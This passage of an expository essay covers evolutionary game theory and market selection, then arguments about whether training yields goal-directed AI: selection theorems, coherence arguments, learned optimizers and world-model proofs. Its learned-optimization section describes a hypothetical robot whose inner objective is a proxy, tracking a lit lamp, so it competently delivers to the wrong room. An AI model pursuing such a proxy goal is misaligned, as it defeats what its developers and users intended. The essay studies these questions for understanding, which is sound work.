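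The imitator in their theorem copies its opponent's last action if the opponent earned more; otherwise it repeats its own. The opponent knows this rule and the imitator's starting action, never makes a mistake, and tries only to maximize its total payoff lead over the imitator. Even this opponent can build an unlimited lead only if the game contains a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which every action loses to another. There, the opponent can win every round by playing whatever beats its own previous action. In all other games with finitely many actions, its total lead has an upper limit, however long they play.

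In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each chooses whether to swerve. Suppose each earns 3 if both swerve and nothing if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 4. If the imitator starts by swerving, an opponent who drives straight gains a lead of 3. But the imitator then copies the opponent, and both earn nothing for as long as the opponent keeps driving straight. An opponent who wanted high payoffs for itself would swerve every time and earn as much as the imitator. The imitator is therefore "unbeatable" only in the sense that it can't fall far behind, and it may avoid falling behind by keeping both players' payoffs low.

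Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Once Beaten, Never Again*, proved that the same limit of one round's lead applies to a wider class of games, namely two-player games in which a single shared function tracks how much either player gains by changing action. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) shows that imitation can be beaten in some games with more than two players. For games that need not be symmetric, *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) gives a much stricter condition, under which actions have a fixed order of strength and their payoffs do not depend on what opponents do.

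### A rule that wins at first and loses later

Whether an optimizing rule does well also depends on which other rules remain. In *Axelrod Meets Cournot*, Dixon, Wallis and Moss (2002) simulated two-firm markets with no costs and a price equal to 1 minus total output. Each firm's rule set its output as a fixed amount plus some multiple of its rival's last output. They began with a tournament in which each of 19,702 rules played against every rule, including itself.

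The best-reply rule in this market is to produce 0.5 minus half the rival's last output. The winning rule was close to it, at 0.49 minus 0.414 times the rival's output, and the best-reply rule earned over 98% as much as the winner. A "copycat" rule, which matches the rival's output, earned less than half as much because it copied poor rules as well as good ones.

Dixon and colleagues then applied the replicator dynamics to a smaller set of 1,176 rules. When firms did not change rules at random, the population usually moved close to the copycat rule, and firms restricted output almost as much as a monopolist would. Selection had removed the poor rules that copycats had previously copied, so copycats mostly met each other. When more firms received new rules at random, the population stayed varied and moved back towards near-best replies.

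Without random changes, the most common rule in the population was to produce 0.04 plus 0.846 times the rival's output. Two firms that follow this near-copycat rule earn about 0.125 each, compared with 0.111 for two best-repliers. When the two kinds meet, the best-replier earns about 0.114 and the near-copycat about 0.110. In a population with only these two rules, near-copycats therefore displace best-repliers once they make up more than about 11% of it, even though they earn less in direct encounters.

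These copycats match output regardless of profit, while Schipper's imitators copy whoever earned the most. As a result, the copycats keep output low and the price high, whereas Schipper's imitators raise output until the price barely makes production worthwhile. Neither result supports a general rule that imitation beats optimization.

### Investors who maximize the wrong thing

In financial markets, investors who do well control more wealth, so selection can act on investment rules without any births or copying. Suppose an investor can repeatedly stake any part of their wealth on a bet that doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. The investor maximizes expected wealth by staking everything every time, because each unit staked returns 1.2 on average. After ten bets, expected wealth is about 6.2 times the starting amount, but that average combines a 0.6% chance of having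 1,024 times as much with a 99.4% chance of having nothing. The first loss leaves the investor with nothing to stake, and a loss is certain to come eventually.

Another investor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. If they stake a fraction *f*, the expected change in the logarithm is

0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest when 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. Wealth then grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. In a typical run of 100 bets, with 60 wins, it grows about 7.5-fold. Staking 40% would raise expected wealth by 8% per bet, twice as much as staking 20%, but the investor's wealth would gradually shrink towards nothing.

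Both investors optimize and know the true odds, but they maximize different quantities. Someone who stakes a fifth of their wealth out of habit does exactly as well as the investor who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Even a mistaken investor can outlast a well-informed one. An investor who maximized the expected logarithm but wrongly thought the chance of winning was 0.55 would stake 10%, and their wealth would still grow by about 1.5% per bet.

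*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys models in which prices also depend on what traders do. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, all traders save the same fraction of their wealth and differ only in how they invest. Wealth flows to those whose investments come closest to maximizing expected log wealth. A rational trader with correct beliefs but a different attitude to risk can therefore lose out to a trader with mistaken beliefs.

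Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) reached a more favourable result by letting traders choose how much to save. If traders are equally patient and can bet on every possible event, and total wealth stays within fixed limits, then traders with correct beliefs survive and those who remain wrong about a recurring event lose almost everything, whatever their attitudes to risk.

The reason lies in how traders spread their spending over possible futures. Each buys more consumption for the events they think likely, until no further trade is worthwhile. For any two traders *i* and *j*, this implies

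value to *i* of one more unit ÷ value to *j* of one more unit = constant × (probability *j* gave to events so far ÷ probability *i* gave to them).

If *i* is right and *j* is wrong, the events that occur will increasingly be ones that *i* thought more likely than *j* did, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. The value of another unit of consumption to *i* can't fall to zero, because total wealth is limited. Its value to *j* must therefore grow without limit, which happens only as *j*'s consumption falls towards zero.

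This argument assumes that the value traders place on an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Such traders would never stake everything on one bet, so the theorem excludes the investor who went broke in the earlier example. A very patient trader with slightly wrong beliefs can also outlast an impatient one with correct beliefs. Blume and Easley found that when traders can't bet on every event, those with mistaken beliefs can survive and even drive out those with correct beliefs, partly because a mistaken belief can lead a trader to save more.

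In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) asked whether selection favours firms that maximize profit, and whether a market under selection behaves like one in which every firm maximizes profit from the start. Schipper counts their work and Sandroni's as support for Friedman in models of a whole economy. Firms in such models usually take prices as given, whereas Schipper's imitators get ahead by changing the price their rivals face. He also cites work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that don't maximize profit may survive even when the model includes entrepreneurs and capital markets.

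## Repeated games, where strategies can respond to the past

Selection removes cooperation from the one-round prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation can survive when the same two players meet repeatedly. The payoffs in each round are the same as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. After each round, the players play another with continuation probability δ. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a δ of 0.9 gives ten rounds on average.

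### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and expect 3/(1 − δ) each. A player who always defects gets 5 from tit-for-tat in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Tit-for-tat therefore resists always-defect if

3/(1 − δ) > 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

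which simplifies to δ > 1/2. Resisting every rival takes a longer game. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 from tit-for-tat every other round, which beats steady cooperation unless δ is at least 2/3.

With δ = 0.9, the expected totals are:

| Payoff to | against always-cooperate | against tit-for-tat | against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
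| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always-defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Always-defect is also a best reply to itself. In a population of defectors, tit-for-tat spreads only if its share exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. Selection can therefore lead to cooperation or defection, depending on where the population starts.

### Strategies that earn the same

Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate differ only in how they respond to a defection. If nobody defects, they earn the same, and only chance changes their shares. Among these three strategies, tit-for-tat *weakly* dominates always-cooperate, meaning it never earns less and sometimes earns more. The proof that dominated strategies die out works only if the dominating strategy earns more by at least some fixed margin in every population. Tit-for-tat's advantage is 9 times the share of defectors, so it falls to zero as they disappear.

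Suppose that 60% of the population always cooperates, 40% plays tit-for-tat, and a few defectors arrive. Rare defectors do better than average when always-cooperate makes up more than 4/9 of the population, so they spread. Under the continuous replicator equation, they reach about 21% before tit-for-tat's gains drive them out. Always-cooperate ends up with about 26% of the population, and selection no longer acts against it. If always-cooperate had started above 8/9, the defectors would have taken over completely.

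Torstensson (2005), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and a Refinement of the Neutral Stability Criterion*, gives another three-strategy game in which a weakly dominated strategy shrinks but never disappears. He also describes a process that does remove such strategies, in which people keep switching to whichever pure strategy is currently doing best and every strategy keeps a small minimum share. Because of that minimum, the rare strategies against which a weakly dominated strategy does worse never disappear.

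Always-cooperate can survive in other games too. Ramazi and Cao (2019), in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, studied a repeated game of chicken with a fourth strategy, suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent. Always-cooperate survives from some starting points, whatever the payoffs.

### Why no strategy is safe for good

An evolutionarily stable strategy must be a best reply to itself. If another strategy is an equally good reply to it, the stable strategy must also score higher against that other strategy than the other strategy scores against itself. Tit-for-tat fails this second condition because it and always-cooperate score the same in every pairing. Always-defect fails it because the same is true of always-defect and suspicious tit-for-tat.

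Boyd and Lorberbaum proved in a 1987 paper in *Nature* that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the game is likely enough to continue. A rare strategy that ties with the common one can gain an advantage when a third strategy arrives. Suppose a few people in a tit-for-tat population play tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. They earn the same as everyone else until a few suspicious players arrive, who defect first and then copy their opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat and a suspicious player take turns defecting, which earns tit-for-tat 23.7. Tit-for-two-tats keeps cooperating after the first defection and earns 27, so it spreads. If it passes about 65% of the population, the suspicious players start to spread too, because they earn 32 against it.

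García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this kind of route an indirect invasion. A strategy that ties with the existing one drifts in and allows a third strategy to spread that could not have spread without it. For example, always-cooperate can drift into a tit-for-tat population and allow defectors to spread. Suspicious tit-for-tat can drift into a population of defectors and allow the spread of a strategy that cooperates twice before copying its opponent. With the payoffs above, this cooperative strategy can spread once suspicious tit-for-tat exceeds about 10% of the population.

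*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) studied how stable the repeated game's many neutrally stable strategies are. No rare newcomer can outperform a neutrally stable strategy, although some can match it. As the 2018 paper explains, when the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium has an indirect invasion leading out of it. To check this by simulation, García and van Veelen let strategies evolve without limiting their complexity. Populations of 512 and 1,024 players cycled between cooperation and defection.

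The theory predicts that the population moves from one Nash equilibrium to another, and at each equilibrium everyone is playing a best reply. So these cycles don't show that selection preserves strategies no rational player would use. The theory does rule out a best strategy that stays for good once established.

The argument depends on exact ties, so anything that breaks them can change the result. *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (Schlag, 1993) subtracts a small amount from a player's payoff for each internal state the player's strategy needs. Tit-for-tat needs two states and always-cooperate only one, so always-cooperate has an advantage in a tit-for-tat population. Always-defect also needs only one state, and it is the only pure strategy to which a population always returns after a small disturbance. But as the game gets longer and the deduction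 smaller, an ever smaller group of players who cooperate until the first defection can displace always-defect.

Changing the rules of the game can also remove ties. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) analyses a game that can start over when a player departs from the expected sequence of moves. Every stable sequence in this game is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any departure from it earns less. Small disturbances to these sequences die away.

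### How much of the time a population cooperates

A cycle can include long periods of cooperation or hardly any. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated populations in which strategies depend on the last one or two rounds. Every strategy had at least a 0.01% chance of making each move, so every situation eventually arose and exact ties were rare. Cooperation still usually collapsed because players drifted towards being too lenient. Selection against this is very weak when defections are rare.

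Population size and mutation made a large difference to how often populations cooperated. Nowak examined donation games, in which a cooperator gives up some payoff so that the other player gains more, and made the loss nearly as large as the gain. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population cooperated nearly all the time when 0.5% to 5% of players adopted a random strategy each generation. When fewer than 0.01% did, it spent more time defecting.

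More mutation helped the population escape defection by introducing strategies like tit-for-tat. In large populations it also maintained a mix of cooperative strategies, which slowed the drift towards always-cooperate. In a population of 100, however, more mutation shortened the periods of cooperation. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) had already found that mutation could increase cooperation, but its simulations used smaller populations.

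However, selection did not always lead to the best outcome. In many repeated games of chicken, players earn most by taking turns. When strategies remembered only one round, populations often settled on a worse pattern, which an efficient turn-taking strategy could not invade. This did not happen when strategies remembered two rounds.

### When players know which round is last

Suppose both players know that the game will last exactly *N* rounds. If a strategy cooperates in the last round whatever has happened before, the same strategy with its last move changed to defection strictly dominates it. Defecting in that round earns 1 or 2 more against every opponent, and no rounds remain for retaliation.

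The only possible outcome of a Nash equilibrium is defection in every round. If anyone cooperated, there would be a last round in which this happened. A player who cooperated in that round could instead defect then and in every later round. They would gain at least 1 in that round and earn at least 1 in each later one, which is all they were getting before.

A strategy that cooperates in the last round only if its partner has always cooperated is only weakly dominated by the version that always defects in that round, because the two do equally well against a partner who has already defected. Lindgren and Verendel (2013) used conditional strategies like this in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* to see whether evolution would reproduce the step-by-step reasoning that leads to full defection.

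Their simple set contains a strategy for each number of rounds from 0 to *N*. Each strategy cooperates for its planned number of rounds or until the partner defects, and then defects. In this set, a mixture strictly dominates the most cooperative strategy. In a two-round game, for example, an even mix of planning zero and one rounds of cooperation earns 1.5, 5 and 7 against partners planning zero, one and two, while planning two rounds earns only 1, 3 and 6. Once the most cooperative strategy is eliminated, the next most cooperative one can be eliminated in the same way. The earlier elimination theorem therefore implies that the replicator dynamics lead to full defection if there are no mutations.

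Lindgren and Verendel added mutations that introduce all *n* strategies at the same rate ε:

rate of change of a share = share × (payoff − average payoff − ε) + ε/*n*.

Lindgren and Verendel set the payoffs at 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for a lone cooperator, and varied the payoffs for mutual defection and for a lone defector. In one ten-round example, these were 0.2 and 1.33. Starting from full cooperation, players defected in earlier and earlier rounds until defection took over. With a high mutation rate, cooperation later returned and collapsed again. With a rate of about 0.00024, it did not return. Lindgren and Verendel also proved that the mostly defecting population is stable whenever mutation is rare enough.

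The extended set adds two types. Convincers cooperate in the first two rounds even if their partner starts by defecting. Followers defect in the first round but start cooperating if their partner cooperated in that round. Among pure defectors, Followers also defect throughout and earn the same, so mutation can gradually increase their share. A Convincer who cooperates until the final round earns 1.6 against a pure defector but 9.33 against a Follower willing to cooperate to the end. Everyone else earns 2, so Convincers can spread once such Followers reach about 5% of the population.

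For low payoffs to defection, these cycles continued at the lowest mutation rates tested, and the range of payoffs that produced them stabilized at a nonzero width. The range was wider in longer games. For some payoffs, the population could either cycle or settle on defection, depending on where it started. But cooperation took up a smaller part of each cycle as mutation became rarer, because Followers took longer to return.

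The cycles show that evolution need not settle at an equilibrium, but the main strategies behind them are each sometimes the fittest. Following is a best reply to pure defection, and convincing is a best reply to Followers. The result depends on which strategies are available. Lindgren and Verendel modelled 29 of the roughly 10³⁰⁸ possible strategies in the extended ten-round game.

### Selfish and fairness-minded learners

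Selection can also act on the way players learn during a repeated game. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021), each player has one probability of cooperating in the first round and a separate probability for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Learners repeatedly consider small random changes to these probabilities. A selfish learner accepts a change only if it increases their own payoff against their partner's current strategy.

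The alternative, called fairness-mediated team learning, accepts some changes that reduce the learner's own payoff. At each step it aims either to increase the two players' combined payoff or to reduce the difference between their payoffs. It chooses the combined payoff with probability

e^(−(payoff difference)² ÷ 2σ²),

where σ measures tolerance of inequality. With σ = 0.1, the value used for the donation game, a fairness-minded learner always aims for the combined payoff when the two players earn the same. The probability is about 61% when they differ by 0.1 and 1% when they differ by 0.3.

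In a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When one learner was fairness-minded, most pairs cooperated. The fairness-minded learner starts to cooperate occasionally because this raises the combined payoff. If its partner exploits this, it makes its cooperation conditional out of concern for fairness. Cooperating then raises the selfish partner's payoff too.

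Both parts of the rule are necessary. A learner whose only objective was the combined payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. When the only objective was fairness, both players received equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness did little better than selfishness alone.

McAvoy and colleagues then applied the replicator dynamics to the two learning rules, using average payoffs after a given number of learning steps. In the donation game, selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 steps. With somewhat more steps, either rule could win, depending on which was more common at the start. With more than about 60, the fairness-minded rule took over even if few players used it at first.

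A selfish learner never earned less than a fairness-minded partner in any of the games studied, but selfish learners did badly with each other. With enough learning steps, the fairness-minded rule did at least as well as the selfish one with either kind of partner. Selection therefore removed the selfish rule, as one would expect of an inferior rule, and left learners that did not try to maximize their own payoff at every step.

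The fairness-minded rule also took over in the other versions of the prisoner's dilemma and in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is best but cooperating alone is risky. Selfish learning could persist in versions of chicken where taking turns pays most, and in the hero game, where players do best by choosing different actions but disagree about who should take which. Two selfish learners usually reached the highest combined payoff in these games, though one of them might get most of it. An unequal split did not put selfish learning at a disadvantage, because the replicator dynamics depend only on average payoffs.

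These results show that a player with enough time to learn can gain from caring about more than their own payoff. The comparison covers only two learning rules, so it doesn't establish that the fairness-minded rule would beat every alternative. McAvoy and colleagues also generally chose the σ for each game that gave the fairness-minded learner the highest average payoff, although they report similar results with σ = 0.25 throughout.

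### Extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), Press and Dyson described strategies that can force a fixed relationship between two players' average payoffs. "Dominate" here means outscoring an opponent, not strict dominance. One extortionate strategy starts by defecting. It then cooperates with probability 0.692 after mutual cooperation and 0.538 after defecting against a cooperator, and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the opponent's average gain over mutual defection is a third of the extortioner's.

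Against a partner who always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in about 64% of rounds. It averages 3.73 per round, while its partner averages 1.91. The partner has no better option, since always defecting would earn only 1. But two extortioners playing each other also earn only 1 each, because both defect forever.

This makes extortion a poor strategy once it becomes common. Always-cooperate can spread among extortioners because it earns 1.91 against them. If these are the only two strategies, the replicator dynamics lead to a population that is 4/9 extortioners. Extortion does worse against tit-for-tat because the two end up in mutual defection. A rare extortioner therefore earns 1 in the long run, while tit-for-tat players earn 3 with each other.

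Extortion can still help cooperation emerge. In a population of defectors, extortioners earn the same as everyone else, so they can spread by random drift. If they exceed about 52% of the population, always-cooperate can spread too. García and van Veelen summarize later work by Hilbe and colleagues as showing that extortion can be a catalyst for cooperation but is never a stable outcome of evolution. Extortion spreads when its victims are common and declines when too many others use it, so none of this requires a dominated strategy to survive.

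An extortioner does better if it rarely meets other extortioners and its partners adapt selfishly. In simulations by McAvoy and colleagues, selfish learners who faced a fixed extortioner learned to cooperate fully, while fairness-minded learners did not. McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 60 students played 60 rounds against a computer without knowing what their opponent was.

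Besides the extortionate strategy described above, the computer used three others. One was strongly generous, meaning that the computer bore most of any shortfall from full cooperation. Both strategies gave participants the same reward for cooperating more. Participants' cooperation rose from 31% in the first three rounds to 85% in the last three against the generous strategy, but only from 31% to 33% against the extortionate one.

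McAvoy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people care about fairness. The difference disappeared when participants knew in advance that they were playing a computer, which fits this interpretation. But participants might also have refused to give in because they were trying to teach a stubborn opponent to cooperate, and stopped trying once they knew the opponent was a computer.

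## The case that training produces goal-directed policies

People who study trained AI systems often argue that training tends to produce goal-directed policies, such as one that makes a robot find another way to the kitchen when someone locks a door. This claim is more ambitious than the claim that the survivors of selection play best replies.

Training is in one respect a more favourable setting for the claim, because a system that trains alone on a fixed set of tasks faces fixed payoffs. Most of the dominated strategies in the earlier games survived because payoffs kept shifting with the population. Systems that train against each other still face shifting payoffs.

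### Deriving the agent from what the process rewards

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes a research programme for working out what kind of agent a process such as natural selection, machine training or competition for profit will select. A selection theorem describes some feature of the agents that succeed in a broad class of environments, such as whether they have a model of the world or what form their goals take. Many such theorems only describe the best behaviour, so a further argument has to show that the process would find it.

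The Kelly criterion, one of Wentworth's examples, generalizes the earlier case of the investor who staked a fifth of their wealth. Suppose an agent makes a long series of independent bets on the same terms and can stake any fraction of its wealth each time. An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth at every bet will, with probability one, eventually overtake any rival whose expected logarithm grows more slowly, and its lead will grow without limit.

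The proof is short. Each bet multiplies wealth by a random factor, so the logarithm of wealth after *n* bets is its starting value plus the sum of *n* independent terms. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value, which we can call *g* for the rival and *g*\* for the maximizer. Therefore

ln(maximizer's wealth ÷ rival's wealth) ÷ *n* → *g*\* − *g*,

which is positive, and the ratio of their wealth grows roughly like e^((*g*\* − *g*)*n*).

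A habitual stake can match a calculated one only while the bets stay the same. Suppose a dealer picks one of two coins at random before each bet and shows the investor which it is. One coin wins 60% of the time and the other 75%, and both pay even money. Wealth grows fastest in the long run, by about 7.8% per bet, if the investor stakes 20% of it on the first coin and 50% on the second. An investor who stakes the same fraction on both coins can do no better than 6.5%, by staking 35%. After 200 bets, the investor who adjusts the stake is typically about 13 times as rich as the one who doesn't.

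Selection for wealth therefore favours investors whose stakes follow the probabilities. But an investor with a note listing the right stake for each coin would do just as well, so the theorem does not show that the survivors calculate anything.

In a review of *Selection Theorems*, the commenter DragonGod praised the programme but doubted that theorems about agents would cover every system that matters. For example, a language model that has only learned to predict text does not fit the usual picture of an agent with goals.

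### The money pump

Coherence arguments start from the idea that some patterns of preference are self-defeating. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again but three pennies less, and a trader can repeat the process until the agent runs out of money.

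If the agent had refused every trade, it would have the same apple and more money. This proves that cyclic preferences lead to a dominated course of action if the agent values the money, considers each offer by itself and regards the last apple as no better than the first.

Ruling out cycles only lets us rank the agent's options. Fuller coherence theorems add conditions on how it chooses between gambles. An agent that meets them behaves as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to each outcome and chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Wentworth argues that any other strategy is dominated, so we should expect a selection process to select the strategy that dominates it, other things being equal. This holds only if the process can find the better strategy and rewards the difference.

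### Whether coherence rules anything out

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah replied that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his point with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. The creature perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch the creature actually makes after a given history and 0 to anything else. Since some behaviour isn't goal-directed, maximizing a utility function can't by itself imply having a goal in the ordinary sense.

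The same defence works for the fruit trader, who might enjoy trading in a circle. Grace compares this to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them.

In a comment on *Selection Theorems*, Shah wrote that coherence arguments need an additional assumption, such as a resource that the agent values only as a means to other ends. Throwing away such a resource is a loss whatever the agent's final aims are. Shah did not conclude that AI systems will lack goals.

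### Preferences with gaps

DragonGod objects that coherence theorems assume too much about preferences. The theorems require that preferences stay the same over time and don't depend on how the agent reached its present position. Preferences must also be complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

An agent can have incomplete preferences and still be impossible to money-pump. For example, a firm might have two owners, each of whom can veto any change of plan. Plan A earns the first owner 3 and the second 1, while plan B earns them 1 and 3. The first owner would veto a move from A to B, and the second would veto a move from B to A. If the firm were indifferent between the plans and had plan B, it would accept a version of A that paid each owner 0.1 more. The second owner would still veto that, so the firm's preferences are incomplete.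 Yet no series of trades can leave the firm worse off, because it accepts only changes that leave both owners at least as well off.

Wentworth reached a similar conclusion after failing to apply coherence theorems to financial markets. He argues that an agent with internal state may behave like a group whose members have different utility functions, avoiding only changes that hurt some member and benefit none.

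These examples refute the claim that every unexploitable agent maximizes a single utility function, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that every such agent has goals. The firm still works towards outcomes that both owners want, and if a competitor blocked one way of raising both owners' profits, the firm would look for another.

### Competition and scarce resources

Grace accepts that coherence doesn't strictly imply goal-directed behaviour but thinks it makes such behaviour more likely. She argues that an agent's coherence depends on what happens inside it as well as on what an observer can see. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple has a reason to resolve the conflict and will probably drive off.

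In Grace's example, an AI assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then switches to a $6 one that allows only evening visits. If the assistant wants a good membership and more money for the user but weighs the two inconsistently, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though some utility function would rank this sequence first.

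An agent that can notice such waste has a reason to revise its preferences. Developers also have a reason to correct the agent, and less wasteful rivals have an advantage over it. Grace expects revisions to keep most of what the agent already wanted and remove the conflict. For example, an assistant that cares inconsistently about money and memberships is much more likely to become a shrewder buyer than to start valuing one exact sequence of purchases.

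Training can supply the missing assumption when it scores outcomes. A delivery robot that keeps driving in circles drains its battery and delivers fewer parcels, so its score falls, even if some utility function ranks circling above everything else. Training discourages such cycles only when they lower the score in situations that arise during training. A robot with cyclic preferences among three equally priced wrapping papers would lose nothing if switching between them were free.

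Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these pressures are. She notes that humans remain inconsistent in well-known ways after hundreds of thousands of years, and that coherence arguments don't clearly apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

### Searching instead of storing answers

Another argument concerns the procedure that training builds inside a system. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) asked when a trained system will itself be an optimizer. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameter settings for those that score well, but the system it produces usually isn't one. An image classifier, for example, may be the product of a long search for accuracy without searching for anything itself. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer, and a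 trained system that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that training is more likely to produce learned optimizers when tasks are varied and memory is limited. Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building with 100 rooms in a ten-by-ten grid, joined by 180 corridors. It could store the best next move for every combination of current room and destination in a table with 9,900 entries. If cleaners close a different corridor each day, the table needs about 1.8 million entries, and if they close two, about 159 million. A program that searches a map for the shortest open route needs only the map, a list of closures and a short set of instructions, however many corridors the cleaners close.

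For training to produce a program that searches, small adjustments to the system must be able to build it up, and the system needs enough computation to run a search each time it acts. Training must also favour compact solutions over the giant table, either because memory is scarce or because simpler solutions are easier to find. Even then, training could produce a rule of thumb instead, such as "head towards the destination and go around anything closed", which is also compact and is faster to use than search. Search has a clear advantage only where such rules often fail, as in a building full of dead ends.

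A learned optimizer needs some measure for scoring its options, and this inner objective may differ from the outer objective that training rewards. Suppose the robot earns a point for each parcel it delivers to the right room. During training, only the person expecting a parcel switches on the lamp outside their door. A robot that searches for routes to the addressed room would earn every point, and so would one that searches for routes to the lit lamp. If someone later leaves a lamp on by mistake, the robot that searches for the lamp will plan an efficient route around any closed corridors to the wrong room.

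Inner alignment is the problem of making the two objectives match, and outer alignment is the problem of choosing a reward that captures what the developers want. If the robot earned a point whenever a parcel left its tray, it could pursue what training rewarded and still leave every parcel on the floor. The argument from varied tasks gives a reason to expect learned optimizers to have goals, but little reason to expect those goals to be the intended ones. People often cite human evolution as a precedent, since selection for reproduction produced humans who want many other things.

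### What a capable agent must know

A search procedure can compare routes only if it predicts where each move leads. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve enough multi-step goals must have learned such predictions, whatever its design or training. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to every other state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term more loosely, for systems such as video generators.

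The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully, never randomizes, and receives a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a room and then opening a door, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action truly leads from one state to another with probability *P*, then the agent's choices determine an estimate of *P* that satisfies

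|estimate − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.007 at depth 10,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of attempts. We give the agent a goal that requires it to turn left or right and then try the door ten times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its first turn is a bet on whether the door will open more than *r* times.

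| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

As we raise *r*, an optimal agent switches from right to left at 3, so the door must open about three times in ten. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, which still gives us a rough estimate of how often the door opens. More attempts give a finer estimate. By repeating this for every action and pair of states, we can recover a model of the whole environment without looking inside the agent.

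The result depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the very next state while its choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best. They also point out that the "model" in the good regulator theorem of 1970 can be a policy that takes the same action in every state, so the theorem does not show, as it appears to, that anything able to control a system must model it.

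Real agents rarely succeed at every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested a weaker condition in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tried, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The model they recovered was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a version that requires good performance only on average and allows the agent to randomize. Its main step relates regret, the proportion by which an agent falls short of the best possible chance of success, to how often it makes the worse bet:

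regret = chance of the worse bet × (difference between the two chances of success ÷ the better chance).

If the two bets succeed 80% and 20% of the time, an agent that chooses the worse one 10% of the time has a regret of 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5%. Any agent with lower regret must choose the better bet more than 90% of the time, so it must somehow distinguish the two cases.

The same reasoning applies when the agent can't see everything. If a corridor looks the same before and after someone unlocks the door at its end, an agent that bets well on whether the door will open has to remember whether it has been unlocked. Nayebi stresses that an agent has to make only the distinctions its tasks test.

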